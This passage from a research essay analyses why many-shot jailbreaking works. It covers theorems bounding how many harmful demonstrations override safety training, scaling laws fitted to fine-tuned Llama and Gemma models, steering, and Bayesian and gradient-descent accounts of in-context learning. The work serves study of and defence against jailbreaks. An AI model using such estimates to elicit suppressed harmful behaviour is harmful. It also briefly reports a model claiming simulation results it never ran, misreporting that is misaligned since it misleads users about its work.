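Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the harmful part, and safety training aims to make it small. Wei and colleagues score the harmfulness of a reply from 0 to 1, and the risk of a prompt is the average score of the replies to it. Their theorem states that k harmful demonstrations bring the model's risk on a harmful request to within ε of the purely harmful part's risk, provided that

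k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/λ + ln 1/ε)

Δ is a lower limit on the evidence in one demonstration. For every harmful request, the harmful part's most likely reply must be more than e^Δ times as probable under P_H as under P_S. In the two-hypothesis rule, λ is the prior and e^Δ is the lower limit on the Bayes factor.

The proof takes two steps. First, the gap in risk between the mixture and its harmful part is at most (2/λ) × P_S(prompt)/P_H(prompt). Second, each demonstration contributes a factor below e^(−Δ) to that ratio of probabilities, so the ratio is at most e^(−kΔ). The gap is therefore at most (2/λ)e^(−kΔ), and requiring this to be no larger than ε and solving for k gives the bound.

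With invented values, the bound gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| λ | ε | Δ | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.693 (a Bayes factor of 2) | 15 |
| one in a million | 0.1 | 0.693 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 18 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |

Cutting λ a thousandfold again raises the number of demonstrations needed by ten. The number in the first row is 15, compared with ten under the two-hypothesis rule, mainly because ε = 0.1 requires the harmful part to have about 90 per cent of the weight instead of half.

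A matching theorem covers demonstrations of refusal, with ln 1/(1 − λ) in place of ln 1/λ. Since λ is tiny in an aligned model, that term almost vanishes, and Wei and colleagues connect this with their finding that one or two refusals were enough to defend a model. But the bound gives only a sufficient number of refusals. With λ at 0.001, ε at 0.1 and Δ at 0.693, the bound is five refusals, although the mixture is already within 0.001 of the safe part's risk with none. The theorem also leaves out any adversarial text the defence has to counter, so it is weak support for the defence.

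The proof depends on two further assumptions. The first is that a request is equally probable under both parts, so only replies count as evidence. The second is that neither the harmful part nor the safe part changes how it answers a request based on what came before, so demonstrations can only shift weight between the two. In a real model, demonstrations also change the style of replies.

### The theorem that a long enough prompt exists

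In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result, that if training leaves a behaviour with any probability above zero, some prompt can bring it out. Their theorem covers prompts made of any kind of text, including demonstrations, and they measure prompt length in sentences.

They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour and split the model into an ill-behaved part with weight α and a well-behaved part with weight 1 − α. The theorem needs two conditions. The ill-behaved part must have an average score of γ or lower, with γ below zero, whatever prompt precedes it. The two parts must also stay distinguishable: for text drawn from the ill-behaved part, each new sentence has to favour that part by more than β on average, measured in log-odds. Then for any ε above zero there is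 a prompt of

(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences after which the model's next sentence has an expected score below γ + ε. The proof takes its prompt from the ill-behaved part itself. Each sentence multiplies that part's relative weight by at least e^β on average, so the model as a whole converges to it.

The formula closely resembles the one from Wei and colleagues, who cite this work, but some of its extensions are less obvious. If a developer starts the prompt with text that encourages good behaviour, the guaranteed length grows in proportion to the length of that text. If the developer samples n replies and shows only the best, the guaranteed length grows by only (ln n)/β, which is less than one sentence for 100 replies when β is 5. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user has to supply more text than in a single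 prompt.

Wolf and colleagues also estimated the quantities for Meta's Llama 2 models, on personality and opinion traits such as agreeableness. Nobody knows how to extract the ill-behaved part of a model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to show the bad version of the trait. They estimated ln 1/α at 18 to 30, which puts the prior between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, those values give a guaranteed length of only two to seven sentences. In an experiment with the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the fitted values implied that behaviour would change after about three sentences, close to what they observed.

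They found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the base model, and conjectured that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish. An example with invented numbers shows how that could backfire. If a base model has α = 0.01 and β = 1, the main term, (ln 1/α)/β, is 4.6 sentences. Training that lowers α to one in 100 million makes the behaviour a million times rarer, but if it also raises β to 5, the term falls to 3.7 sentences and the behaviour becomes slightly easier to bring out.

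The fivefold difference supports only weak conclusions, though, because β measures every difference between two distributions, including the narrower range of wordings that reinforcement learning produces.

### Predicting well without Bayes' theorem

The second step of the argument, that a good predictor has to infer the source, is true of an ideal predictor, which real models only approximate. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* points out that a model can match the Bayesian predictor's optimal accuracy without working the same way. The GINC results give some reason to take this seriously. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, an LSTM predicted its pretraining data slightly worse than the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers, yet it reached 96 per cent accuracy on prompts where they reached 81 and 85 per cent. Skill at predicting pretraining text therefore doesn't determine how well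 a model infers a concept from demonstrations.

Direct tests of Bayesian updating in language models have given mixed results. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues showed models sequences of flips of biased coins. The models broadly updated as Bayes' theorem requires, and most of their errors came from poor priors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports worse results on harder problems. Models that answered without first reasoning step by step gave inconsistent probabilities and failed to compute even simple posteriors reliably. Reasoning helped all the models on one of the tasks, and Google's Gemma-4-31B then stayed mostly consistent over as many as ten rounds of evidence. A model could fail such problems and still weigh characters roughly correctly, since pretraining gives it far more practice at that. But given these results, we can't assume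 that language models do exact Bayesian updating.

### Are demonstrations independent evidence?

Of the assumptions, independence fits the measurements worst. Under the simple rule, every demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds, but under Anthropic's power law the gains shrink as demonstrations accumulate. For a behaviour with a probability of 0.001 at one demonstration, an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, the power law puts the crossover at about 99 demonstrations. If the starting probability is one in a million, the crossover is at about 397. Reducing the starting probability a thousandfold therefore raises the crossover by about 300 demonstrations, compared with ten under the simple rule.

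Claude 2.0's results raise the same problem. With 205 demonstrations, its harmful-response rate for violent or hateful requests was still below one half. If the prior was one in a million, the simple rule implies a Bayes factor below 1.07 per demonstration. Yet an assistant that complies must be far more than 1.07 times as likely to fully answer a harmful request as one that refuses. Part of the mismatch comes from averaging over requests with different priors, which makes any curve more gradual. The rest probably comes from repetition, since after ten compliant replies an eleventh is fairly predictable under either hypothesis and adds little evidence.

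*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) addresses this by discounting the evidence so that it grows more slowly than the number of examples. This repairs the rule, but the discount comes from the observed power laws, so the repaired rule can't explain them. Independence also implies that order doesn't matter, because a product is the same in any order. But in GINC, rearranging the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

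### Is the set of sources fixed?

In the models of Xie, Wei and Wolf and their colleagues, demonstrations can only select a source that already exists. In *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this skill recognition and contrast it with skill learning, in which a model picks up a new pattern from the prompt. They describe experiments in which small transformers trained on a few linear functions behaved as if they were choosing among those functions by Bayesian inference, while transformers trained on many more functions could fit new ones.

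Skill learning can be consistent with Bayes' theorem, since a predictor with a broad enough prior can also fit functions that weren't in its training data. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that a family of Bayesian predictors captured the different strategies that models learned from mixtures of tasks. The more serious difficulty for the Bayesian account is deciding what the sources are in a large model. If a theorist can add a new source after each surprising experiment, the account will fit any result.

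The predictions depend on which sources we assume. If there are only a harmful and a safe source, a demonstration of ordinary help has a Bayes factor of about 1, because both sources would answer a harmless request in the same way. Such demonstrations should then have no effect, but they made one version of OLMo more willing to answer harmful requests. Adding a source that complies with everything fits that result better. Dai and Patel designed their mixed prompts to test whether harmless and harmful examples contribute to a single tendency to comply or to more specific beliefs about harmful requests.

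### Does the harmful source survive training?

A mathematical result about reinforcement learning supports the claim that it does. Developers usually add a penalty, based on KL divergence, for moving far from the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* is the title of a 2022 paper on the consequences, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proves that the ideal result of such training is a reweighted copy of the starting model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) writes out the formula with the strength of the penalty, here called b:

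π*(x) = (1/Z) × π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/b)

π₀(x) is the probability of reply x before training, π*(x) is its probability afterwards, r(x) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With b at 1, a reward lower by 6.9 makes a reply a thousand times less likely relative to the alternatives. No finite reward makes it impossible. And if the reward penalises a harmful reply equally whatever precedes it, training lowers the log-odds by the same amount at every number of demonstrations. This resembles Anthropic's finding that training moved the intercept and left the slope alone, although Anthropic measured the slope on a different scale.

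The formula describes an ideal end point that actual training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training early. The formula also applies to replies, and a reply can keep a small probability even if no coherent harmful character produces it.

Evidence from inside models is more direct. Marks and colleagues review studies in which characters learned in pretraining remain after later training. In one, an internal feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters also controlled the misbehaviour of fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. In another, the direction in activation space that marks a model as an assistant already existed in the base model. Marks and colleagues caution that current methods may be better at finding representations that survive from pretraining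 than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Are the sources distinguishable?

All three theorems need demonstrations that are more probable under one source than under the others. Whether they are depends on how the rest of the prompt presents them. When Liu and colleagues framed harmful answers as documents, the answers had almost no effect on Gemini. The Bayesian account can easily explain this. A careful assistant is about as likely as a reckless one to be given such documents, so the Bayes factor is close to 1.

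Training could have the same effect. A model might learn from many examples that users sometimes paste in conversations with a compliant assistant, and that the real assistant then refuses. Such conversations would then stop being evidence about the real assistant. This may be what happened when Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the curve in Llama 3.1 8B. If so, the fine-tuning reduced the Bayes factor, and the prior hardly mattered. Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out such a defence, because it assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets.

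### If training drove the prior to zero

If a source has a prior of exactly zero, its posterior stays at zero after any number of demonstrations, because each update multiplies zero by a Bayes factor. The required prompt length in both bounds is then infinite, so the theorems give no reason to expect a longer prompt to succeed.

A very small prior on the harmful source is a poor substitute for a prior of exactly zero. If each demonstration has a Bayes factor of 2, the prior would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁶² to keep the harmful source below even odds after 205 demonstrations, and a longer prompt would overcome even that. A prior of exactly zero is also hard to verify. A language model gives every token some probability, so every harmful reply remains possible in principle, and no test of replies can show whether a harmful source still contributes to them.

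Deleting the source would not guarantee safety either. In GINC, models failed on concepts absent from pretraining, which suggests that demonstrations could not restore a deleted source. But Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) found in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* that small transformers could combine familiar elements in new ways even on prompts that no source in the training data could have produced, for which the Bayesian posterior is undefined. A model with that ability might still comply with harmful requests by combining abilities and knowledge that training has to leave in place, such as answering questions, following a pattern and knowing the relevant facts.

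## Testing the Bayesian account on fine-tuned models

If safety fine-tuning only lowers the prior of a harmful source, the harmful behaviour should start out less likely, but each demonstration should count for as much as before. Anthropic's power law can't be used to test this directly because none of its three numbers is a prior. Arora and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to derive a law that contains priors, and fitted it to models before and after fine-tuning.

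### A scaling law with priors

Suppose all the demonstrations come from one of two possible sources. That source assigns each demonstrated reply a probability P₊, and the other assigns it a lower probability P₋. The sources have priors ρ₊ and ρ₋. Each demonstration multiplies a source's weight by the probability that source assigns to the reply, so after n demonstrations the weights are proportional to ρ₊P₊ⁿ and ρ₋P₋ⁿ. The predicted probability of the next demonstrated reply is the average of P₊ and P₋ under those weights.

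Arora and colleagues also multiply n by an efficiency coefficient, K, which gives their law:

P(next demonstrated reply) = [ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

When K is 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem for n identical demonstrations. When K is 0.1, ten demonstrations count as one. The formula includes K because a real demonstration has many tokens and some demonstrations are more informative than others.

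The log-odds of the demonstrated source follow from the same weights:

log-odds after n demonstrations = log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + K × n × log(P₊/P₋)

This is the simple rule from the previous section, with K log(P₊/P₋) in place of log B. For example, take these invented values: a prior of 0.001, P₊ of 0.8, P₋ of 0.4 and K of 0.1. Each demonstration multiplies the odds by about 1.07, so the two sources become equally probable after about 100 demonstrations. The predicted probability of the demonstrated reply rises from 0.40 with no demonstrations to 0.60 at 100 and 0.79 at 150. It can never exceed P₊, which is 0.80 here.

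Fine-tuning could delay this curve's rise by lowering the prior, slow the rise by lowering K, or reduce the curve's final level by lowering P₊. Arora and colleagues treat the P values as the model's knowledge of each task. If fine-tuning only reweights the sources, ρ should change while P stays the same.

### Suppressing a source in small models

Arora and colleagues first tried this on GINC, the artificial data that Xie and colleagues generated from a handful of hidden sources. Arora's team used five sources in equal proportions, so they knew the true priors. They trained GPT-2-style models with between 1 and 16 layers, using about the same amount of computation for each size. The models with one or two layers did not learn in context, so the averages below exclude them.

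They scored each law by dividing its root-mean-square error by the average probability being predicted. When they fitted the laws to whole curves, the Bayesian law and its three rivals all had errors of 0.027 or 0.028. When they fitted the laws to only the first 5 per cent of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law's error was 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for a logistic curve and 0.114 for the bounded power law.

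That lead over the power law depended on how little of the curve the laws had to work with. These are the average errors on the rest of the curve:

| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian law | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law therefore helps most when extrapolating from only a few points. This could be useful to a developer who can run only short tests, but it is weak evidence that the models update by Bayes' theorem. The fitted parameters are somewhat better evidence, since the priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been, and K rose when each demonstration was longer.

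Next, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned the models on text from just one of the five sources. With enough supervised fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to that source. In the smaller models, modest amounts of training moved the prior a lot and left the P values mostly intact, as the Bayesian account predicts. The larger models fit the account less well, because their prior moved much more slowly while their P values began to change after about the same amount of training as in the smaller models. Heavy fine-tuning changed task knowledge at every size.

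DPO changed more than the prior. Arora and colleagues trained on pairs whose preferred text came from the favoured source and whose rejected text came from one of the others. This lowered the P values of all the sources, including the favoured one. DPO rewards the gap between the preferred and the rejected text, so it can succeed while making both less likely. DPO also changed the shape of the curves, and all four laws fitted worse the more DPO a model had received. We should therefore be cautious about estimating a prior from the curve of a model that has had a lot of preference training, as many chat models have.

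### Llama before and after instruction-tuning

Arora and colleagues then turned to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They used two question-answering tests, three sets of yes-or-no personality questions and a set of harmful requests, and filled each model's prompt with as many demonstrations as would fit. Averaged over these tests, the four laws had almost the same error:

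| Law | Average error |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 0.160 |
| Bayesian law | 0.163 |
| Bounded power law | 0.164 |
| Power law | 0.168 |

Most of the differences were not statistically significant. A law without priors described real models about as well as one derived from Bayes' theorem, so we can't tell from the quality of the fit which is right. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not prove it.

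The error also differed widely between tests, which the averages don't show. The Bayesian law's error was at most about 0.11 on the personality questions, but on harmful requests it ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 for Gemma 2B. The other laws did about as badly. Some of the difference may come from dividing by the average probability, which inflates the error when that probability is small. Still, all the laws were least accurate on the test closest to real refusals.

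Another weakness of that test was that, to avoid paying for a classifier, Arora and colleagues measured only the probability of a three-word opening shared by all the demonstrated replies. A model could learn to copy those words without becoming more willing to give the harmful answer that followed.

Their last experiment compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-tuned model had lower priors for harmful replies and for the three undesirable personalities, but with enough demonstrations the posterior still approached one in both versions. They concluded that instruction-tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge". However, their own fitted values show changes in K and P₊ as well:

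| Test | K, base | K, instruction-tuned | P₊, base | P₊, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

(The personality tests have two values of P₊ because the fit covers answers with the trait and answers without it.)

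Taken literally, the first row means that with unlimited demonstrations, the base model would produce the harmful opening 85 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned model only 39 per cent of the time. A change in the prior alone can't lower the ceiling like this. On the personality tests, the ceiling rose instead, and K fell by more than half.

These values are all uncertain because different combinations of ρ, K and P can produce nearly the same curve, which also weakens the claim that only the prior changed. It is safer to conclude that instruction-tuning made the harmful behaviours less likely at the start and that demonstrations could still bring them back.

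### Steering and demonstrations in one equation

A stronger test would change the prior directly and check whether the curve moves as predicted. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* attempts this with activation steering.

The main experiments used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and five sets of statements, one each for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The model answered Yes or No to whether it would say each statement. Yes matched the personality for half the statements and No for the other half, so the model couldn't succeed by always giving the same answer. The researchers gave it up to 128 demonstrations of matching answers and recorded the probability that it would give another matching answer.

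The steering vector for each personality was the model's average activation over prompts with answers that matched the personality, minus its average over prompts with the opposite answers. Steering added this vector, multiplied by a strength m, to the activations at one layer. A negative m steered the model away from the personality.

There is a reason to expect steering to act like a change in the prior. If a linear classifier can read the personality off the activations, its log-odds are a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, plus a constant. Adding m copies of a vector changes that sum by m times a fixed amount, a, whatever the prompt contains. A different prior would also shift the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt. The full law is:

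log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of demonstrations, b is the log-odds with no steering and no demonstrations, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, makes each further demonstration count for less. The probability of a matching answer is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), so higher log-odds mean a higher probability. (An intermediate equation in the paper has this sign reversed.)

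The researchers fitted the four constants at some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others. Predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. Setting the log-odds to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured ones.

To see what the formula implies, take γ = ln 2 and α = 0.5. With no steering and a prior of 0.001, b is −6.91. Dividing 6.91 by 0.693 gives 9.96, and squaring that gives about 100 demonstrations. With a prior of one in a million, b is −13.8 and the answer is about 400. (The power law gave the same numbers in the previous section, because this γ equals the negative log-likelihood at crossover.) Steering moves these points considerably:

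| Steering term, a·m | Prior of 0.001 | Prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 165 | 521 |
| 0 | 99 | 397 |
| +2 | 50 | 291 |

If the law holds, steering a model away from a behaviour only delays the crossover, like raising the intercept in Anthropic's power law. Near the crossover, though, a little steering can make a large difference.

### How far the steering results generalise

The results also held in several other models. For Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.97 for behaviour, and 0.91 and 0.97 for crossover points. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 began to match the personality after only a few demonstrations, and the correlation was again 0.98. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

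Steering followed the law only within limits. For the first three personalities, the log-odds rose roughly linearly with m between −3 and 3, and this range was half as wide for the two kinds of nihilism. Much stronger steering pushed the probability of a matching answer towards one half, even after many demonstrations. Steering usually worked only in one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini.

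The high correlations are weaker evidence for the law than they seem, because the researchers held out steering strengths but not shot counts. Every fit used data from the full range of 0 to 128 demonstrations. The correlations show that the law can predict behaviour at a held-out steering strength, but not that it can predict behaviour at 128 demonstrations from behaviour at eight.

They also don't establish that steering changes a prior. In the data, steering adds a roughly constant amount to the log-odds, as a fixed amount of extra evidence would. The law applies to instruction-tuned models, but the study did not compare them with their base versions, so it doesn't show which of the constants fine-tuning changed.

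Most of the experiments also assumed only two hypotheses, the personality and its absence. The exception was a task in which the model learned to swap three sentiment labels, and the correlation there was 0.96. Swapping labels is still very different from responding to a real harmful request, which a model can refuse, partly answer or fully answer in many wordings.

### The discount that Bayes' theorem does not supply

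The more basic problem is that the discount comes from the observed power law, not from Bayes' theorem. Under that power law, the negative log-likelihood of the nth demonstration falls as n^(−α). The steering law uses the sum of these values over N demonstrations as the evidence, and this sum is roughly proportional to N^(1−α). The discount factor N^(−α) is the ratio of this sum to the total that Bayes' theorem would give for independent demonstrations.

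Arora and colleagues also estimated K by fitting the law to the data. On harmful requests, the fitted K for the instruction-tuned Llama was 0.035, so about 29 demonstrations counted as one. On one of the question-answering tests it was 1.54, so each demonstration counted as more than one. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine K, so the law can fit either fast or slow learning.

The two laws also make different predictions. Suppose that under both, the crossover comes at 100 demonstrations when the prior is one in a thousand. If training then lowers the prior to one in a million, the crossover moves to about 200 under Arora and colleagues' law, because its log-odds rise linearly with the number of demonstrations. Under the steering law with an α of 0.5, it moves to about 400. An experiment that lowered a model's prior by a known amount, perhaps by steering, could distinguish the two laws.

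Finally, both groups fitted averaged data. In the steering study, each measurement was an average over 100 randomly chosen prompts. If the model switched abruptly from one answer to the other on each prompt, but at a point that varied between prompts, the average would still rise as a smooth S-shaped curve without gradual updating on any single prompt. The steering researchers point out that people, too, can look close to optimal as a group when individuals are not.

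### The martingale test

Since quite different formulas fit these curves, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a property that Bayesian predictions must have whatever the prior. They chose the martingale property. Given some data, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one:

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁…zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁…zₙ)

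The experimenter estimates the right-hand side by letting the model generate the observations in between, recording its next prediction, and averaging over many runs. Because the observations come from the model itself, they contain no new information about the world and shouldn't change its prediction on average.

For example, someone who starts with every bias of a coin equally likely and sees three heads and one tail should put the chance of another head at 4/6, or 2/3. If the next flip is heads, the estimate rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, it falls to 4/7. Weighting these by their probabilities gives (2/3 × 5/7) + (1/3 × 4/7) = 2/3, so the expected estimate after the next flip equals the current one.

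The requirement applies when the order of the data carries no information. In that case a predictor that fails the test can't be exactly Bayesian, though passing wouldn't prove that it was.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In the simplest experiment, they showed a model 50 flips of a biased coin and let it generate more. When it generated 25 flips, most results stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Failures were more common when it generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model clearly failed the main test except GPT-3.5, which departed from the Bayesian prediction in other versions of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short statements about patients' symptoms and diseases.

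They also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the right rate as the data grew. In GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 it shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the right rate. Falck and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse on the coin test than the largest GPT-3 model because they had been instruction-tuned. If so, fine-tuning can affect how a model updates as well as its prior.

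Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This conclusion is well supported for exact updating but matters less for approximate updating. They point out that small errors add up as a model generates more data. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step goes wrong at least once in 22 per cent of runs of 25 steps and 63 per cent of runs of 100. For this reason, they put more weight on the shorter runs.

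### How much the departures cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exactly Bayesian and ask how much worse this makes their predictions. They measured the difference as extra prediction loss in bits, where a 50 per cent forecast for a coin flip has a loss of one bit. They first mixed 1 per cent of a uniform guess into the models' predictions to keep the loss finite. After 256 flips, Qwen2.5-7B's loss per prediction was 0.020 bits higher than an ideal Bayesian predictor's, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 bits higher. For the smaller model, this corresponds to an average error of about four percentage points in the probability of heads.

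They also compared the models with a non-Bayesian rule that uses the frequencies seen so far. After one head and no tails, that rule gives tails a probability of zero. The models kept some probability for outcomes they hadn't yet seen, and with few examples their predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones. With 256 examples, the Bayesian and frequency rules make nearly the same predictions. The comparison rules out raw frequencies, but it can't clearly separate Bayesian updating from adding one to every count, because that rule is itself Bayesian with a uniform prior.

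Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order sensitivity to positional encoding, the signal that marks where each token stands in the prompt. When they restarted the position numbers at each demonstration in Qwen2.5-7B, the variation between orderings fell by a factor of about 21. The same change badly damaged performance on a task where the first demonstration mattered. Order can also be informative in a conversation. An assistant that complied five times and then began refusing is in a different state from one that did the reverse, so sensitivity to the order of harmful demonstrations isn't necessarily a failure of Bayesian reasoning.

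A low average loss is also weaker evidence that a model predicts rare behaviours accurately. If the right probability of a harmful reply is one in a million and the model gives it one in a thousand, the loss rises by only about 0.0014 bits per prediction. A model could therefore do very well on coin flips while giving a harmful source a thousand times too much weight.

### Newer tests of belief updating

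In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt started with five answers that the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't guarantee it.

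Other experiments have tested whether models update by the correct amount. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips, one at a time, to seven Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models' estimates of the coin's bias usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models' estimates tended to stay too close to one half, while larger models often became too confident. If the same is true of demonstrations of compliance, larger models would need fewer of them than Bayes' theorem implies. This would fit Anthropic's finding that larger models learned faster from demonstrations, though coin flips differ greatly from demonstrations of compliance.

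In another task, the models saw a person's film ratings and had to infer which of four types of viewer the person was, then predict their rating for a new film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. In the Bayesian account, a model has to infer the source and then act on it, and these results suggest that a model can get better at the first step without reliably getting better at the second.

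The coin-flip study by Gupta and colleagues was more favourable to the account. It also found that when a prompt stated the coin's bias and showed a run of flips, the flips had more influence than the statement. Examples can evidently outweigh an explicit instruction even when nothing harmful is involved.

When models answered without written reasoning in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, their errors were also often errors of size. Asked to identify a fictional protein from a series of measurements, recent models often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, they came close to the exact posterior when a formula existed. When the problem needed a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run, and solved the problem only after the researchers let it execute code.

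Those successes came from working through Bayes' theorem in text, whereas under the Bayesian account the model updates implicitly in a single pass. The answers given without reasoning are a closer comparison for many-shot prompts, and they were less accurate.

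## The gradient-descent account: demonstrations as temporary training

If a language model doesn't apply Bayes' theorem exactly to the demonstrations in its prompt, it may instead do something close to training on them. According to the gradient-descent account, attention has the effect of changing the weights to reduce the model's error on the demonstrations, but only during a single pass through the prompt.

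This would partly explain how a few demonstrations can outweigh many fine-tuning examples. How far a training example moves a model depends on the step size, and the implicit steps needn't be as small as the ones developers use, so twenty large steps could undo many small ones. But there is much stronger evidence that a transformer can work this way than that chatbots actually do.

### One training step as one layer of attention

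The basic result comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, in which von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) studied linear regression. In the simplest case, a learner predicts y by multiplying x by a single weight, w. Its loss on N examples is half the average squared error:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weight by

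Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the weight starts at 0, and η is 0.2. The errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each by its input gives −2 and −8, which average −5, so the weight rises by 0.2 × 5 = 1. At input 3 the learner now predicts 3. The examples follow the rule y = 2x, which gives 6, so one step has moved the prediction halfway from 0 to the correct value.

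Attention can reach the same prediction without changing a weight. The layer has to use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax (the operation that makes attention weights positive and makes them add up to one). For each example, the layer multiplies the example's input by the new input to get a score. It then multiplies each example's output by its score, adds up the results and scales the total by η/N:

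prediction = 0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3

Gradient descent and attention give the same result because they do the same multiplications in a different order. Gradient descent combines the examples into a weight and then applies it to the new input, while attention compares each example with the new input and then combines the examples. When the starting weight isn't zero, the attention layer has to sum the errors instead of the outputs. Von Oswald and colleagues give matrices that do this for inputs and outputs of any size.

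Each additional layer performs another gradient-descent step. Each layer also subtracts the part it has predicted from each example's stored output, which leaves 1 and 2 after the first layer. The second layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 to the prediction, raising it to 4.5, and a third layer raises it to 5.25.

Matrices chosen by hand show only what a transformer could do, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on random regression tasks, mostly with ten examples, each with ten inputs. On 10,000 new tasks, a single trained layer of linear attention made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. The match held for inputs larger than any in training, and after correcting for scale, the researchers found that the trained weights looked like the hand-built ones. The similar weights are unusually strong evidence that the layer had learned gradient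 descent, because different procedures can give the same answers but are unlikely to have the same weights.

Theory supports the result for this simple design. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one gradient step. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), Ahn, Cheng and colleagues found that linear transformers trained on random tasks learn a variant of gradient descent that rescales its steps by different amounts in different directions. Von Oswald and colleagues' deeper models also beat plain gradient descent and matched a variant that corrects for the shape of the data.

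All these transformers were given only regression problems. A single layer with ordinary softmax attention could not match a gradient step, although two attention heads can come close if one subtracts the other's error. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax attention may instead learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, a related method that gives more weight to examples similar to the one being classified. The hand-built layer also needs each example's input and output in one token, whereas text spreads them over many. A transformer with an extra softmax layer learned to merge them, then performed about as well as one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

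### From regression to language models

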